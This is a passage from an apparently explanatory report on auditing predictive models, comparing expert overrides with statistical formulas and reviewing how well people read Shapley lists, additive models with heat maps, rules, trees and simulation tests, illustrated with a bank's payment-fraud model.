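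Ganzach's figures suggest that this is because the available features predict the outcome only weakly, so even a large change in how someone combines them has little effect on accuracy. Adding scatter to a formula for the diagnoses raised the explained variance by only 0.002. The effect was not statistically significant, but the test had less than a 10% chance of detecting an effect of that size. An auditor therefore shouldn't cite the result as showing that the experts' rule was wrong.

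Ganzach makes a different argument against the experts: if a statistical model couldn't detect the pattern in 861 cases, no clinician could have learned it from experience. This is a good argument against defending a weak interaction by saying "I have seen many cases like this." It is less convincing if the expert's reason comes from something other than case experience, such as knowing how hospitals define a diagnosis.

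The experts may have learned the rule from their profession. Clinical psychologists of the 1950s were trained to look for pathology, and they gave pathological signs extra weight. In an earlier study of child abuse cases, Ganzach found that expert social workers instead gave extra weight to a family's strengths, which their training emphasized, and did so more than people outside the profession. The two jobs are different, so both groups could be right. But when an expert finds an interaction "obviously wrong", an auditor should ask whether that judgment reflects the cases or the expert's training.

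### Two rules that held up

In his 1969 paper, Goldberg tried several other ways to find useful combinations in the profiles, including typologies, Bayesian methods and the perceptron, an early neural network. None did better than a simple additive formula on new cases. He later tested 65 nonlinear rules that clinicians commonly used, and only one was significantly related to what the additive formula missed, which is no more than chance would produce.

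Almost 30 years later, Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, found two combinations that did help, both taken from an earlier analysis of the clinicians' own ratings. One measured the scatter among the scales associated with psychosis, and the other measured it among those associated with neurosis. He fitted a formula to a separate set of 402 profiles and tested it on Meehl's 861, then repeated the test with the two sets swapped.

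| Tested on | Additive formula | With the two scatter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Meehl's 861 profiles | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| The other 402 profiles | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The clinicians who relied most on the psychotic scatter rule also tended to have the most accurate nonlinear judgments. So Meehl was partly right that clinicians used valid combinations, though these helped much less than he had expected. The same ratings contained a third scatter rule, taken across both kinds of scales, that did not help predict the diagnoses. An auditor who accepted all three rules on the clinicians' authority would have included this useless one, but dismissing them all because of clinicians' general record would have lost the two good ones.

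The useful rules also have a checkable explanation. Under the classification system of the time, one strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis, even if the others were absent. The highest psychotic score should therefore count for more than it would in an average. In some cases, hospital staff had seen the MMPI results before making the diagnosis, so the rules might have predicted only the staff's habits. Ganzach checked this by testing the rules separately on patients whose diagnoses did not depend on the test, and they worked at least as well.

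### The broken leg

Meehl also gave his opponents their best example. In it, a sociologist's formula gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday night. Nobody would stick with the formula after learning that Professor X broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast.

Grove and Meehl use simple arithmetic to dispute many clinicians' belief that they often see broken legs. Suppose an expert and a formula each make a yes-or-no prediction about each of 1,000 payments and disagree on 100. They are equally accurate on the other 900, so the expert is more accurate overall if he or she is right about more than 50 of the 100. The comparisons seldom found that experts were more accurate, so in most fields experts can't have been right in most of their disagreements with the formula.

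The argument applies to all the disagreements together, and Grove and Meehl acknowledge that broken-leg cases may be a small part of them. In 20 of the 100 disagreements, the expert might know a decisive fact and be right in 18 of them. In the other 80, the expert might only be weighting the same facts differently, or inconsistently, and be right in 30.

| Policy | Correct decisions in the 100 disagreements |
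|---|---|
| Always follow the expert | 48 |
| Always follow the formula | 52 |
| Follow the expert only on decisive facts | 68 |

A bank that scored all its overrides together would conclude that they did harm and ban them, missing out on 16 correct decisions. It would do better to record the reason for every override before the outcome is known and score each kind of reason separately. Grove and Meehl suggested letting experts overrule the formula only when their reason clears a high threshold, but in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this. The clinicians in their comparisons often had no formula in front of them, so their disagreements with it are only indirect evidence about an expert who sees a model's output and overrides it.

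Grove and Meehl give two reasons why the broken leg is convincing. Anyone can verify it by looking at the cast, and everyone agrees on how a broken leg affects a person's movements, whatever their theory of human behavior. Most objections to predictions about people have neither property. A clinician who overrules a formula because a prisoner "has finally accepted responsibility" relies on an uncertain observation and an uncertain link between that observation and reoffending.

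A broken leg also has to be information that the formula lacks. An investigator who objects to the score for large transfers to new payees usually isn't reporting a broken leg, because the model already includes the size of the transfer and whether the payee is new. The investigator is disputing how to combine those features, which is the task experts have done worst.

| Objection | Does the model have this fact? | What the auditor can do |
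|---|---|---|
| "Large transfers to new payees are riskier than that" | Yes | Compare the score with what happened to such payments |
| "The bank telephones these customers before releasing the money" | No | Check the call records and find out whether the calls will continue |
| "This customer reported a stolen phone an hour ago" | No | Confirm the report and hold this payment |

The stolen phone is closest to the broken-leg case, and it justifies overruling one score without changing the model. The bank's telephone calls affect every payment in one cell of the table. Past outcomes can't settle the objection about them, because the bank called in all of those cases. Luchins argues that clinicians need to know causes because they want to change outcomes as well as predict them. Grove and Meehl reply that choosing a treatment is itself a prediction about what the treatment will do. They are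 right, but a formula fitted to payments the bank called about can predict only what happens when the bank calls.

### What experts may know without being able to say

Luchins defends clinical expertise more broadly. People can learn to tell which strings of letters follow an artificial grammar without being able to state its rules. When they write down the rules they have worked out, people who use those rules without the same practice do worse than they did. Luchins believes that medical expertise is similar, and that doctors need it to recognize which of a patient's many characteristics should count as a broken leg.

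His best practical example comes from Green and Mehr (1997). Family practice residents were sending 90% of patients with suspected heart attacks to the coronary care unit, including many who weren't having one. Green and Mehr planned to give the residents a card with a formula that used seven findings, take it away, and repeat this over a year. The residents' decisions improved once they had heard about the card, before they received it, and stayed better after it was taken away. They became about as accurate as they would have been with the formula. They had apparently learned which findings to look at.

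Luchins suggests a two-step rule that could explain the residents' success. The doctor admits any patient whose electrocardiogram shows a particular abnormality, called an ST change. The doctor admits other patients only if chest pain is their main complaint and they have at least one other abnormality. This rule contains an interaction, because without an ST change, chest pain counts only alongside another abnormality, but a busy doctor could still remember it. However, nobody asked the residents what rule they used. The study suggests that people can match a formula after learning what matters, but it doesn't show that they can correct one.

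An auditor can take an expert's hunch seriously without a complete explanation. Meehl accepted that a clinician might notice an unusual pattern that the statistical methods of the day could not detect, but once the clinician had turned it into a definite guess, he wrote, "we can check up on him actuarially." Experts should turn their hunches into predictions about cases whose outcomes they don't yet know. Even an expert who can't say what is wrong with a group of payments can usually say which ones are likely to be fraudulent. Banks have some reason to keep such experts in practice. Recht warns that relying on algorithmic decisions erodes expertise, and a bank that loses its experts' skills this way may have nobody left who would notice that the calls have stopped.

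### How far one objection should move the auditor

An expert's objection can be evidence of a fault even when the model is still more likely to be right. Suppose 5% of a model's interactions are faulty, and an expert objects to 40% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones. Among 1,000 interactions, the expert will object to 20 of the 50 faulty ones and 190 of the 950 sound ones. Only 20 of the 210 objections, or 9.5%, are correct. An objection therefore almost doubles the chance that an interaction is faulty, which is a good reason to test it before deciding whether to delete it.

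The auditor can also use the reversed graphs that would have tested Slovic's stockbroker to measure these rates for a particular expert. The auditor counts how often the expert objects to interactions that past outcomes support, and how often the expert objects to reversed copies of them. If the expert objects equally often to both, the objections give no information about direction. Approvals need the same check, because approving a faulty interaction can do as much damage as rejecting a sound one.

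The test of the expert's objection needs a sample large enough to detect the difference the expert claims. Suppose the model implies that 1% of large transfers to new payees are fraudulent, while the investigator thinks the figure is 4%. The auditor checks 100 such payments and sides with the investigator if at least 4 are fraudulent. If the model is right, the auditor has about a 2% chance of wrongly siding with the investigator. If the investigator is right, the auditor has only a 57% chance of confirming the objection. Checking 400 payments with a threshold of 9 frauds keeps the first chance at about 2% and raises the second to 98%.

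If the bank has only a few dozen such payments, their outcomes won't be enough to judge the score. The auditor can then record the objection as unresolved, along with the investigator's reason and the number of cases, and have a person review such payments until there are enough outcomes.

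## Choosing a model form and a display that auditors can read

One of the most common ways to explain an AI decision is to list features, each with a number for how far it moved the output up or down. This list leaves out interactions between features, so an expert who sees only the list cannot object to them.

### What a list of contributions loses

The numbers are usually Shapley values, which average the change a feature makes over every order in which the features can be added to a baseline case. For a large transfer to a new payee, each feature changes the score by +30 if added first and −30 if added second, so both get ½(30 − 30) = 0. An auditor would see two bars of zero length, the same display as for a model that ignored both features, even though the interaction is −60.

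The three-feature payment model gives a more plausible list that is just as misleading. A large transfer to a new payee from a new device scores 70, and each of the three features has a Shapley value of 20. These values and the baseline of 10 add up to 70, so an auditor might expect a familiar device to lower the score to 50, but it would lower it to 10.

When two features are correlated, the bars can also vary misleadingly, because the calculation may assign their combined influence to one of them or split it between both (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025, *FINCH*).

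Showing more numbers per feature would help. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) proposes three: the feature's effect on its own, its effect in the actual case, and the effect of its interaction with all the other features. For the new payee these would be +30, −30 and −60, so the auditor could see that something else in the payment reverses the effect. With 16 features, the auditor would still have to find out which of the other 15 reverses it.

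### Curves and heat maps

The bank could instead use a model whose interactions are all on display. A pairwise additive model adds up a curve for each feature and a surface for each selected pair:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant, and g sets the scale on which the parts add up, usually log-odds when the outcome is a probability. Each *fⱼ* appears as a line graph and each *fᵢⱼ* as a heat map, a grid whose colors show how much a combination of two feature values adds or subtracts. Together, these graphs show an auditor everything the model does.

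Most pairs contribute little, so something has to choose which ones to include. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, do it this way:

1. Fit the best model that uses only single-feature curves.
2. Calculate its error on each case.
3. For each pair of features, cut both into a low and a high range, which sorts the cases into four groups. Predict each case's error from its group's average, and keep the two cuts that predict best.
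4. Rank the pairs by how well they predict the errors, and fit a full surface for each of the top pairs.

The ranking method, FAST, can find the interaction in the payment model even when each feature is present in half of payments. It examines both features together, unlike a decision tree that picks one feature at a time. The single-feature curves leave an error of +15 or −15 on every payment, and the four groups predict these errors exactly.

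On an artificial problem with 11 true pairs and 10,000 cases, FAST put ten of the true pairs at the top but ranked a false pair above the eleventh. It took about ten seconds, while the alternative that was probably most accurate took almost a week. With 100 features, which form 4,950 pairs, FAST needed at least a million cases to rank the pairs well. Correlation also produces false pairs, because a feature that closely tracks another will seem to share its interactions. When Lou and colleagues fitted the full model in their test, the weight on one such pair shrank quickly.

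FAST can also help audit an existing model. The *measure_interactions* function in the InterpretML software toolkit runs FAST on any table of features and targets and returns the ranked feature pairs. An auditor can supply the existing model's scores as the targets.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) uses a pairwise additive model to revisit the project that produced the asthma error. In the 1990s, the project's researchers trained neural networks to predict deaths from pneumonia. On one dataset the networks had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher predicted risk than a random patient who survived.) The researchers decided not to use the networks on patients after a less accurate, rule-based model showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk. They knew several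 ways to correct the asthma error, but they worried about errors they couldn't see, such as a low predicted risk for pregnant women, who might also have received especially aggressive care.

Caruana and colleagues fitted their model to 14,199 of the project's patients, described by 46 features. It used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features and had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.854 without the pairs and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The asthma pattern appeared in one of the graphs, where an expert could delete or redraw it. The graphs also showed two similar patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

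One heat map showed an interaction between age and cancer. Risk rose with age among patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it was highest for the youngest. Caruana and colleagues suggest this is because childhood and adult cancers differ. Like the stockbroker's reasons, this explanation came after the graph, so it needs checking.

A heat map can mislead someone who reads it alone. With each feature in 5% of payments, the payment model's parts for a large transfer to a new payee are:

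| Part | Points |
|---|---|
| Constant | 12.85 |
| New payee curve | +25.65 |
| Large transfer curve | +25.65 |
| Heat map, both present | −54.15 |
| Score | 10 |

The curve for new payees shows the score rising 27 points from known to new, but it doesn't show that the score falls instead when the transfer is large. The bank could keep auditors from misreading the curve by also showing the total score for each of the four combinations of payee type and transfer size.

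A pairwise additive model can't represent an interaction among three features. Suppose the true risk of fraud followed the three-feature payment model, with each feature independently present in 5% of payments. The best pairwise additive model, fitted by least squares, would score a large transfer to a new payee from a new device at about 19 instead of 70. Only 1 payment in 8,000 has all three features. Someone who already knew about the combination could add it as a single on/off feature, and the model would then fit perfectly.

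### Twelve doctors and eight graphs

Lou and colleagues assumed that people can read these graphs. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested this on 12 doctors at a German university hospital, using a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. After a ten-minute video, each doctor examined eight of the model's graphs, called risk functions. Four showed a single feature and four showed a pair of features. The researchers judged that half of the graphs agreed with medical knowledge and half contradicted it.

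For each graph, the doctors judged several yes-or-no statements, such as whether a breathing rate of 35 carried a lower risk than a rate of 30. They were right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Specialists got 89% and residents 78%. Accuracy did not differ much between graphs of one feature and graphs of two, which is encouraging, since a pair is well within the limit that Halford's group found.

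However, this result may make heat maps seem easier to read than they are. The researchers found many of the model's two-feature graphs hard to interpret or check against medical knowledge because their signal was weak, and they picked graphs with relevant medical content for the test. The doctors also worked on one graph at a time and never had to add the values in a heat map to those on the curves for the same two features.

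The doctors also chose which graphs to keep in the model, and they hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.01, where 1 means perfect agreement and about 0 is what chance would produce. Hegselmann and colleagues think the doctors were applying different standards. Some kept most of the graphs and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others kept only the graphs that matched their medical knowledge. If a hospital let one doctor edit the model, the result would depend on which doctor it asked. The hospital would do better to agree in advance on what justifies removing a graph and to record the evidence for each removal.

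The model was small enough to review because the researchers had cut it down.

| Model | Features | Pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise additive, full feature set | 714 | about 254,540 | 0.872 |
| Best neural network | – | – | 0.870 |
| Pairwise additive, fewer features | 34 | 561 | 0.852 |
| Pairwise additive, for review | 34 | 34 | 0.850 |
| Logistic regression, full feature set | 714 | 0 | 0.848 |

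Most of the loss in accuracy came from reducing 714 features to 34. Reducing 561 pairs to 34 lowered AUC by only another 0.002, though a second measure, which focuses on how well the model identifies the patients who die, fell from 0.468 to 0.456. In this case, the pairs that an auditor has no time to read contributed little.

At five minutes a graph, an auditor would need just under six hours to review the 68 graphs in the reviewable model. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmissions with 4,456 terms, which would take 371 hours at the same pace. They suggest that doctors look at one patient at a time, with the terms sorted by how much they affect that patient's risk. This is again a list of contributions, but each pair now has its own entry, so its effect is no longer lost when both features are listed as zero. The doctor still sees only the terms that matter for that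 patient, and could miss an error that affects other patients.

### Rules, trees and arithmetic

A rule can combine any number of features in one line, as in "if the payee is new, the transfer is large and the device is familiar, the score is 10". Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, measured what makes sets of such rules hard to use. Participants read rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of fictional aliens, so that they could not rely on what they already knew. They then predicted a recommendation, checked a proposed one, or decided whether changing one feature would change a recommendation's correctness.

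| Change to the rules | Effect on time per question |
|---|---|
| One more concept built from several features | about 6 seconds longer |
| Defining such concepts separately instead of writing them out in the rules | 8 to 13 seconds longer |
| One more rule | about 1 second longer |
| Repeating a feature in more rules | no significant effect |

The second row is surprising because a named concept shortens the rules that use it. In the payment model, this result would mean that readers were faster with "new payee or large transfer" written out each time than with "elevated risk" and a definition to look up. But the participants saw each concept only briefly, and a bank's investigators, who might use the same label every day, could be faster with the label.

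None of these kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy, but people were significantly less accurate on questions about a changed feature than on simple predictions. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they excluded people who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 recruits. No rule set had more than ten lines. The study shows that people comfortable with logic will take longer over harder rules when they have the time, but it is weak evidence about how a hurried auditor would do with a hundred rules.

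A decision tree can also show interactions of any order, because each path from top to bottom is a combination of conditions. Slack and colleagues compared trees with logistic regression and small neural networks in their experiment on running models by hand. They analyzed the answers of 930 participants who passed a basic check and said they had tried their best.

| | Output for a given input | Output after a change | Both correct |
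|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

With neural networks, participants' accuracy after a change was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But they also did worse with logistic regression than with trees, even though logistic regression has no interactions in log-odds. Using a tree takes a series of comparisons, while the other two models required multiplication and a formula with an exponent. The study somewhat favored trees, because participants could trace a new path through the same drawing but got no blank worksheet for redoing the other models' calculations. Still, arithmetic seems to have been a bigger obstacle here than interactions, and an auditor can leave arithmetic to a computer.

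Trees have a different weakness. They make additive models look as if their features interacted. The payment model's tree splits on the payee, then on the size of the transfer, and ends in scores of 10, 40, 40 and 10. If the last score were 70, the model would be additive, but the tree would have exactly the same shape. An additive model of 16 on/off features, each with a different effect, could need a tree with 65,536 endpoints, when 16 short bars would describe it completely. Trees work well for a few features that interact strongly, but curves are better when a model has many features that mostly don't interact.

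### Probabilities instead of log-odds

Logistic regression and most pairwise additive models of yes-or-no outcomes add up their terms in log-odds, so their graphs usually show log-odds. Doctors can read such a graph correctly, as those in Hegselmann's study mostly did, and still not know how much a patient's chance of dying changes.

*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, whose predicted risk is 10%, and Bob, whose risk is 25%. A feature with a weight of 1.61 multiplies the odds by five for both of them, which raises Alice's risk to 36% and Bob's to 62.5%. If a bank treats anyone above 50% as high-risk, the feature changes the decision for Bob but not for Alice.

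Dervovic and colleagues showed 36 AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JPMorgan, the weights of two-feature logistic models and asked them to predict how the output would change when one feature changed. Participants usually got the direction right. When asked for the size of the change, their most common answer was "don't know", and few of their answers were correct. Answering "don't know" is better than misreading interaction coefficients without realizing it, as the economists did, because a person who knows they are unsure can ask for help.

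The same people were mostly right about the size of the change in a linearized version of each model. It replaces the S-shaped conversion from log-odds to probability with a straight line:

probability = ½ + log-odds / 5.2, limited to the range from 0 to 1

The success rate was 23 to 50 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval). Yet most participants said that neither version was easier to use, so asking auditors which display they prefer may not reveal which one they read correctly.

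The fraud model that starts at log-odds of −3 and adds 2 for each feature shows what linearizing does to an interaction:

| | Logistic | Linearized |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 4.7% | 0% |
| One feature | 26.9% | 30.8% |
| Both features | 73.1% | 69.2% |
| Interaction, in percentage points | +24 | +8 |

Two-thirds of the interaction is gone, and the bank would still hold the same payments at a 50% threshold. The remaining 8 points come from the cutoff at zero.

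On a range of credit and bankruptcy data, linearizing typically reduced AUC by 0.003 or less. But it turns any risk below about 7% into zero and any risk above about 93% into certainty. In one collection of loan data, this happened to around 80% of the predictions from some linearized models. Fraud is rare, so a bank could end up with a risk of zero for nearly all of its payments. The bank could instead keep the logistic model and have software show the probability before and after each change the auditor wants to consider. The auditor would then need no formula, but would have to look at Alice and Bob separately.

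### Adding one feature at a time

FINCH, a tool by Kleinau and colleagues, is designed for interactions among three or more features. It explains one case by narrowing the data one feature at a time, for any number of features. In their bike rental example, the first curve shows the average predicted rentals for each hour, with peaks at rush hour. The user then restricts the data to weekends, which removes those peaks, and then to weekends in winter. The tool draws each new curve against the previous one, so the user can see what the latest feature changed.

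An optional view separates the new feature's average effect from its interaction with the earlier ones. For example, winter reduces rentals overall, which shifts the whole curve down. The reduction is larger than average in the morning and smaller in the evening, and the tool highlights the gap between the shifted curve and the real one as the interaction.

Kleinau and colleagues tested FINCH with five people who were highly experienced in machine learning. All five came to understand the basic curves, some with help, but all struggled with the interaction view. Three eventually felt they understood it, though that is weaker evidence than answering questions correctly. The interaction view may have been hard because it separates the interaction from the average effect. The basic curves contain the same interactions without separating them, and they gave people much less trouble. Pairwise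 additive models make the same separation when they show the interaction in its own heat map, which is another reason to give auditors the total for each combination.

FINCH uses real cases instead of setting features by hand, which avoids creating impossible customers. But this means it can't separate a feature's effect from the effects of correlated features. When it shows that first-class passengers on the *Titanic* survived more often, some of the difference may come from other advantages those passengers had.

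FINCH also needs enough similar cases, because each group includes at least the 5% of cases that best match the chosen features. New payees and new devices occur together in only 0.25% of the bank's payments, so at least 19 out of every 20 payments in that group would lack at least one of them. The curve for transfer size would then barely reflect the score of 70 for payments with all three features. More data wouldn't help, because the group would grow in proportion. FINCH shows how well each group matches the case, and an auditor who sees a poor match should run the model on the exact combination.

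The participants often did something similar, adjusting feature values to see how the prediction changed. It is less clear whether this makes people better auditors. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, reports that interactive explanations improved understanding in one experiment but may have reinforced people's biases in others.

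### What a readable model costs

Caruana and colleagues argue for restricting a model to readable parts because nobody knows in advance which errors to look for. A simplified explanation of a complex model may omit a pattern that will harm someone. With a restricted model, the graphs are the complete model, so an auditor who reads them all has at least a chance to notice the harmful pattern.

A restricted model loses accuracy on patterns it can't represent. If the bank uses a pairwise additive model, the auditor may understand it perfectly, but the model may score a payment at 19 when it deserves 70. If the bank instead uses a complex model and explains it with a simple summary, the model may score a rare payment correctly, but the auditor may misunderstand how the model works.

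Early results suggested that limiting models to single features and pairs sacrifices little accuracy. Lou and colleagues compared pairwise additive models with random forests on ten datasets. Relative to models with only single-feature curves, the pairwise models reduced average error by 16% on numerical outcomes and 19% on yes-or-no outcomes, while random forests reduced it by 17% and 21%. However, the pairwise models used up to 1,000 pairs on the larger datasets, so some had too many to read in practice. On a letter-recognition task, single-feature models were wrong 17.8% of the time, pairwise models 8.6% and random forests 6.2%. Lou and colleagues suggest that pairs do well because limited data makes more complicated patterns hard to estimate. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive on small tabular datasets but weaker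 where high-order interactions dominate.

More recent comparisons are less favorable. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of prediction methods for tables of data, includes the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used pairwise additive model. With tuning and several versions combined, the EBM had an Elo rating of 1292, compared with 1532 for LightGBM, which builds a long sequence of small decision trees, and 1569 for the best method. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a 400-point gap corresponds to ten wins for each loss. LightGBM's 240-point lead means it should beat the EBM on about 80% of datasets. A win can be narrow, so the size of the errors matters too. On average, the best method for each dataset had 14.4% less error than the EBM and 8.3% less than LightGBM.

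The best method's average advantage over LightGBM has since grown from 8.3% to 21.6%, according to the November 2026 results that *TabAbax* (2026) gives for the same benchmark. Many of the top methods are now foundation models, which learn from many tables in advance and then make predictions for a new one. Unless readable models have improved as quickly, they are now further behind. Some may have kept up. For example, *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable neural network, built with a sparse autoencoder, that matched black-box models on two datasets and fell slightly behind some of them on another.

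These figures probably overstate how much worse a restricted model performs in practice, because a model can raise its benchmark score by using any predictive pattern in the data, including harmful ones. A model that used the asthma pattern would have scored better on the hospital records and made worse decisions about whom to admit. Part of a complex model's advantage may come from patterns that an auditor would delete, but nobody can tell how much without finding them.

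A bank can measure its own trade-off by fitting a complex model and a pairwise additive one to the same payments and examining the cases where they differ most. If most of those cases share a few combinations of features, the bank can check the combinations against past outcomes and add the sound ones to the readable model as named features. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a loosely similar method that uses a foundation model to choose the interactions. If the differences are spread across thousands of combinations, the bank has to choose between a less accurate model and one that nobody can read in full. The readable model is then easiest to justify where past data reflect special treatment that may stop, as with the pneumonia patients and the bank's telephone calls.

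| Form | Highest order it can show | Evidence on human reading |
|---|---|---|
| List of Shapley values | 1 | Even a perfect reader can't recover the payment model's interaction |
| Logistic regression weights | 1, in log-odds | 64% correct by hand in Slack and colleagues; few of Dervovic and colleagues' 36 practitioners' answers gave the right size of a change |
| Linearized logistic model | 1, apart from the cutoffs | The same practitioners mostly predicted the size of a change correctly |
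| Curves and heat maps | 2 | Hegselmann and colleagues' 12 doctors judged 83% of statements correctly but barely agreed on which graphs to keep |
| Set of rules | Any | In Lage and colleagues, new concepts slowed readers most; complexity had no significant effect on accuracy |
| Decision tree | Any, up to its depth | 77% correct in Slack and colleagues, before and after a change |
| Small neural network, worked by hand | Any | 60% correct in Slack and colleagues, and close to guessing after a change |
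| FINCH's successive curves | Any, with enough similar cases | All five experts struggled with the interaction view; three eventually felt they understood it |

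## Testing whether auditors can predict the model and catch its errors

Most of the evidence about displays comes from people reading a graph or a rule. Auditors also have to predict what the model will do with a payment that comes without an explanation, which simulation tests measure. They must also notice when the model is wrong, which requires a separate test.

In a forward test, the auditor gets a new case and predicts the output. In a counterfactual test, the auditor sees a case and its output, then predicts the output after a stated change. For example, an auditor of the payment model might be told that a large transfer to a new payee scored 10 and asked what it would score if the payee were known. The correct answer is 40, but an auditor who thinks new payees always raise the score will say something below 10. Counterfactual questions suit interactions well because the effect of changing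 one feature depends on the others.

### What a high score can come from

Hase and Bansal built their simulation tests to rule out four ways a person can do well without understanding the model.

The explanation may give away the answer. Shapley values and their baseline add up to the model's score, so anyone who sees the list for the payment in question needs only addition. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of cases and tested people on others. (In their counterfactual test, people saw the explanation of the original case and predicted the edited one.)

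People also learn from examples alone. To separate this from the effect of an explanation, participants made predictions before they saw any explanations and again afterward. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) gives the two-phase comparison in symbols, where *x* is the original case, *y* its output, *x′* the changed case, *e* the explanation and P the person predicting:

without explanation: ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)

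with explanation: ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

The explanation's value is how much more often ŷ₂ matches the model than ŷ₁ does.

An auditor who knows the subject can predict many of a model's outputs without understanding the model. One of Hase and Bansal's models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 and was right 83% of the time. Someone who always knew the true income could therefore have predicted the model's output 83% of the time without knowing anything about the model. Hase and Bansal chose test cases so that the model was right on half of them, which lowers the score from this strategy to 50%. They also required participants to answer every question, because letting them skip hard cases would inflate their scores.

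Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 answers about the income model and a model that classified movie reviews. Of five kinds of explanation, only LIME, which fits a small additive model around one case, clearly helped with the income data, and none clearly helped with the reviews. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points (±9) from about 71%. Explanations that compared a case with a similar known one raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by about 10 points from 63%.

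Even these two gains are uncertain. Hase and Bansal made 20 overlapping comparisons at the 5% level, which would produce about one significant result by chance. In the forward test, participants also studied the same 16 examples again before their second round of predictions, and some of the improvement may come from that. A separate group that studied the examples twice without explanations would show how much.

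One of their failures looks a lot like an interaction. The model rated a review positive, then switched to negative after three words were replaced. LIME had given each of the original words a weight below 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91, so an auditor adding up the weights would have expected no change. Only 7 of 13 answers were right. The original words may have mattered only in combination, although the replacements, which included "devoid", also had their own effects.

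Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they answered correctly, so an auditor's report that a display is clear is not enough to show that it works.

### Placebos and algorithmic readers

Even a control group with no explanation may be too weak a comparison, because any chart can change how people answer. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) gave some participants a placebo, a bar chart of random feature importances. The 796 participants saw explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices and chose the one they thought would be more accurate, so the study tested people's ability to judge models rather than simulate them.

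| Explanation | 19 numerical features | Eight more features added |
|---|---|---|
| Random importances | 49.5% correct | 60.2% correct |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP (Shapley values) | 52.6% | 69.5% |

In the right-hand column, people with meaningless charts were right 60% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that they picked whichever model displayed the smaller error, which was the correct choice in 6 of the 10 questions. People with SHAP charts scored 19.5 points higher than coin-flipping would, but only 9.3 points higher than people with meaningless charts.

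When people fail a test, either the display lacked the answer or they couldn't extract it. Chen, Johnson and colleagues distinguish these two causes in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* by training an algorithm on the same information that people receive. The researchers asked whether a model's output would rise if one feature increased.

| Explanation | Algorithm, after 1,000 examples | People |
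|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Additive model's feature scores | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% |

The algorithm learned little more with the Shapley values than without them, so better training would not have helped the people who used them. The LIME explanations contained almost all the information needed, and people picked up part of it. Each human figure comes from only 20 people. A bank could run this check before recruiting any auditors.

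Because people are slow and expensive to test, researchers now also use language models to predict a model's answers from its explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can bypass the explanation and predict the answer in some other way. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from specially trained models helped weak predictors and hurt strong ones, apparently because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of themselves did improve predictions, in a different set of tasks. If the value of an explanation depends this much on which language model reads it, a bank can't learn much about its auditors by testing language models instead. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests human users alongside the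 language models, which is safer.

### More correct explanations

Developers usually score explanations by how closely they reflect the model's reasoning, and assume that a higher score means people will understand the model better. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 200 people. Participants saw a jagged curve and predicted whether a simulated AI would call it Class A or Class B. The class depended on one short stretch of the curve, where a peak meant A and a valley meant B. The rest of the curve had random ups and downs of similar size, so participants needed the explanation, which highlighted part of the curve, to know where to look. For some groups, Baer and colleagues shifted the highlighting so that it only partly covered the right stretch. Everyone had 20 practice trials with feedback, then 20 test trials without feedback.

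| Highlighting on the right stretch | Correct predictions | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% correctness than at 100%, and it didn't drop meaningfully further at 55%. The difference between 100% and 85% may be due to chance. Every group saw some highlighting, so the experiment can't show whether a poor explanation is worse than none.

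The results for individuals matter more to someone choosing an auditor. Even with perfect highlighting, only 23 of 51 people reached 80% accuracy, and 11 of those 23 named the wrong rule or no rule. Some may have known the rule but been unable to state it. But an auditor has to explain a rejection to others, so an audit test should require people to state the rule as well as make predictions.

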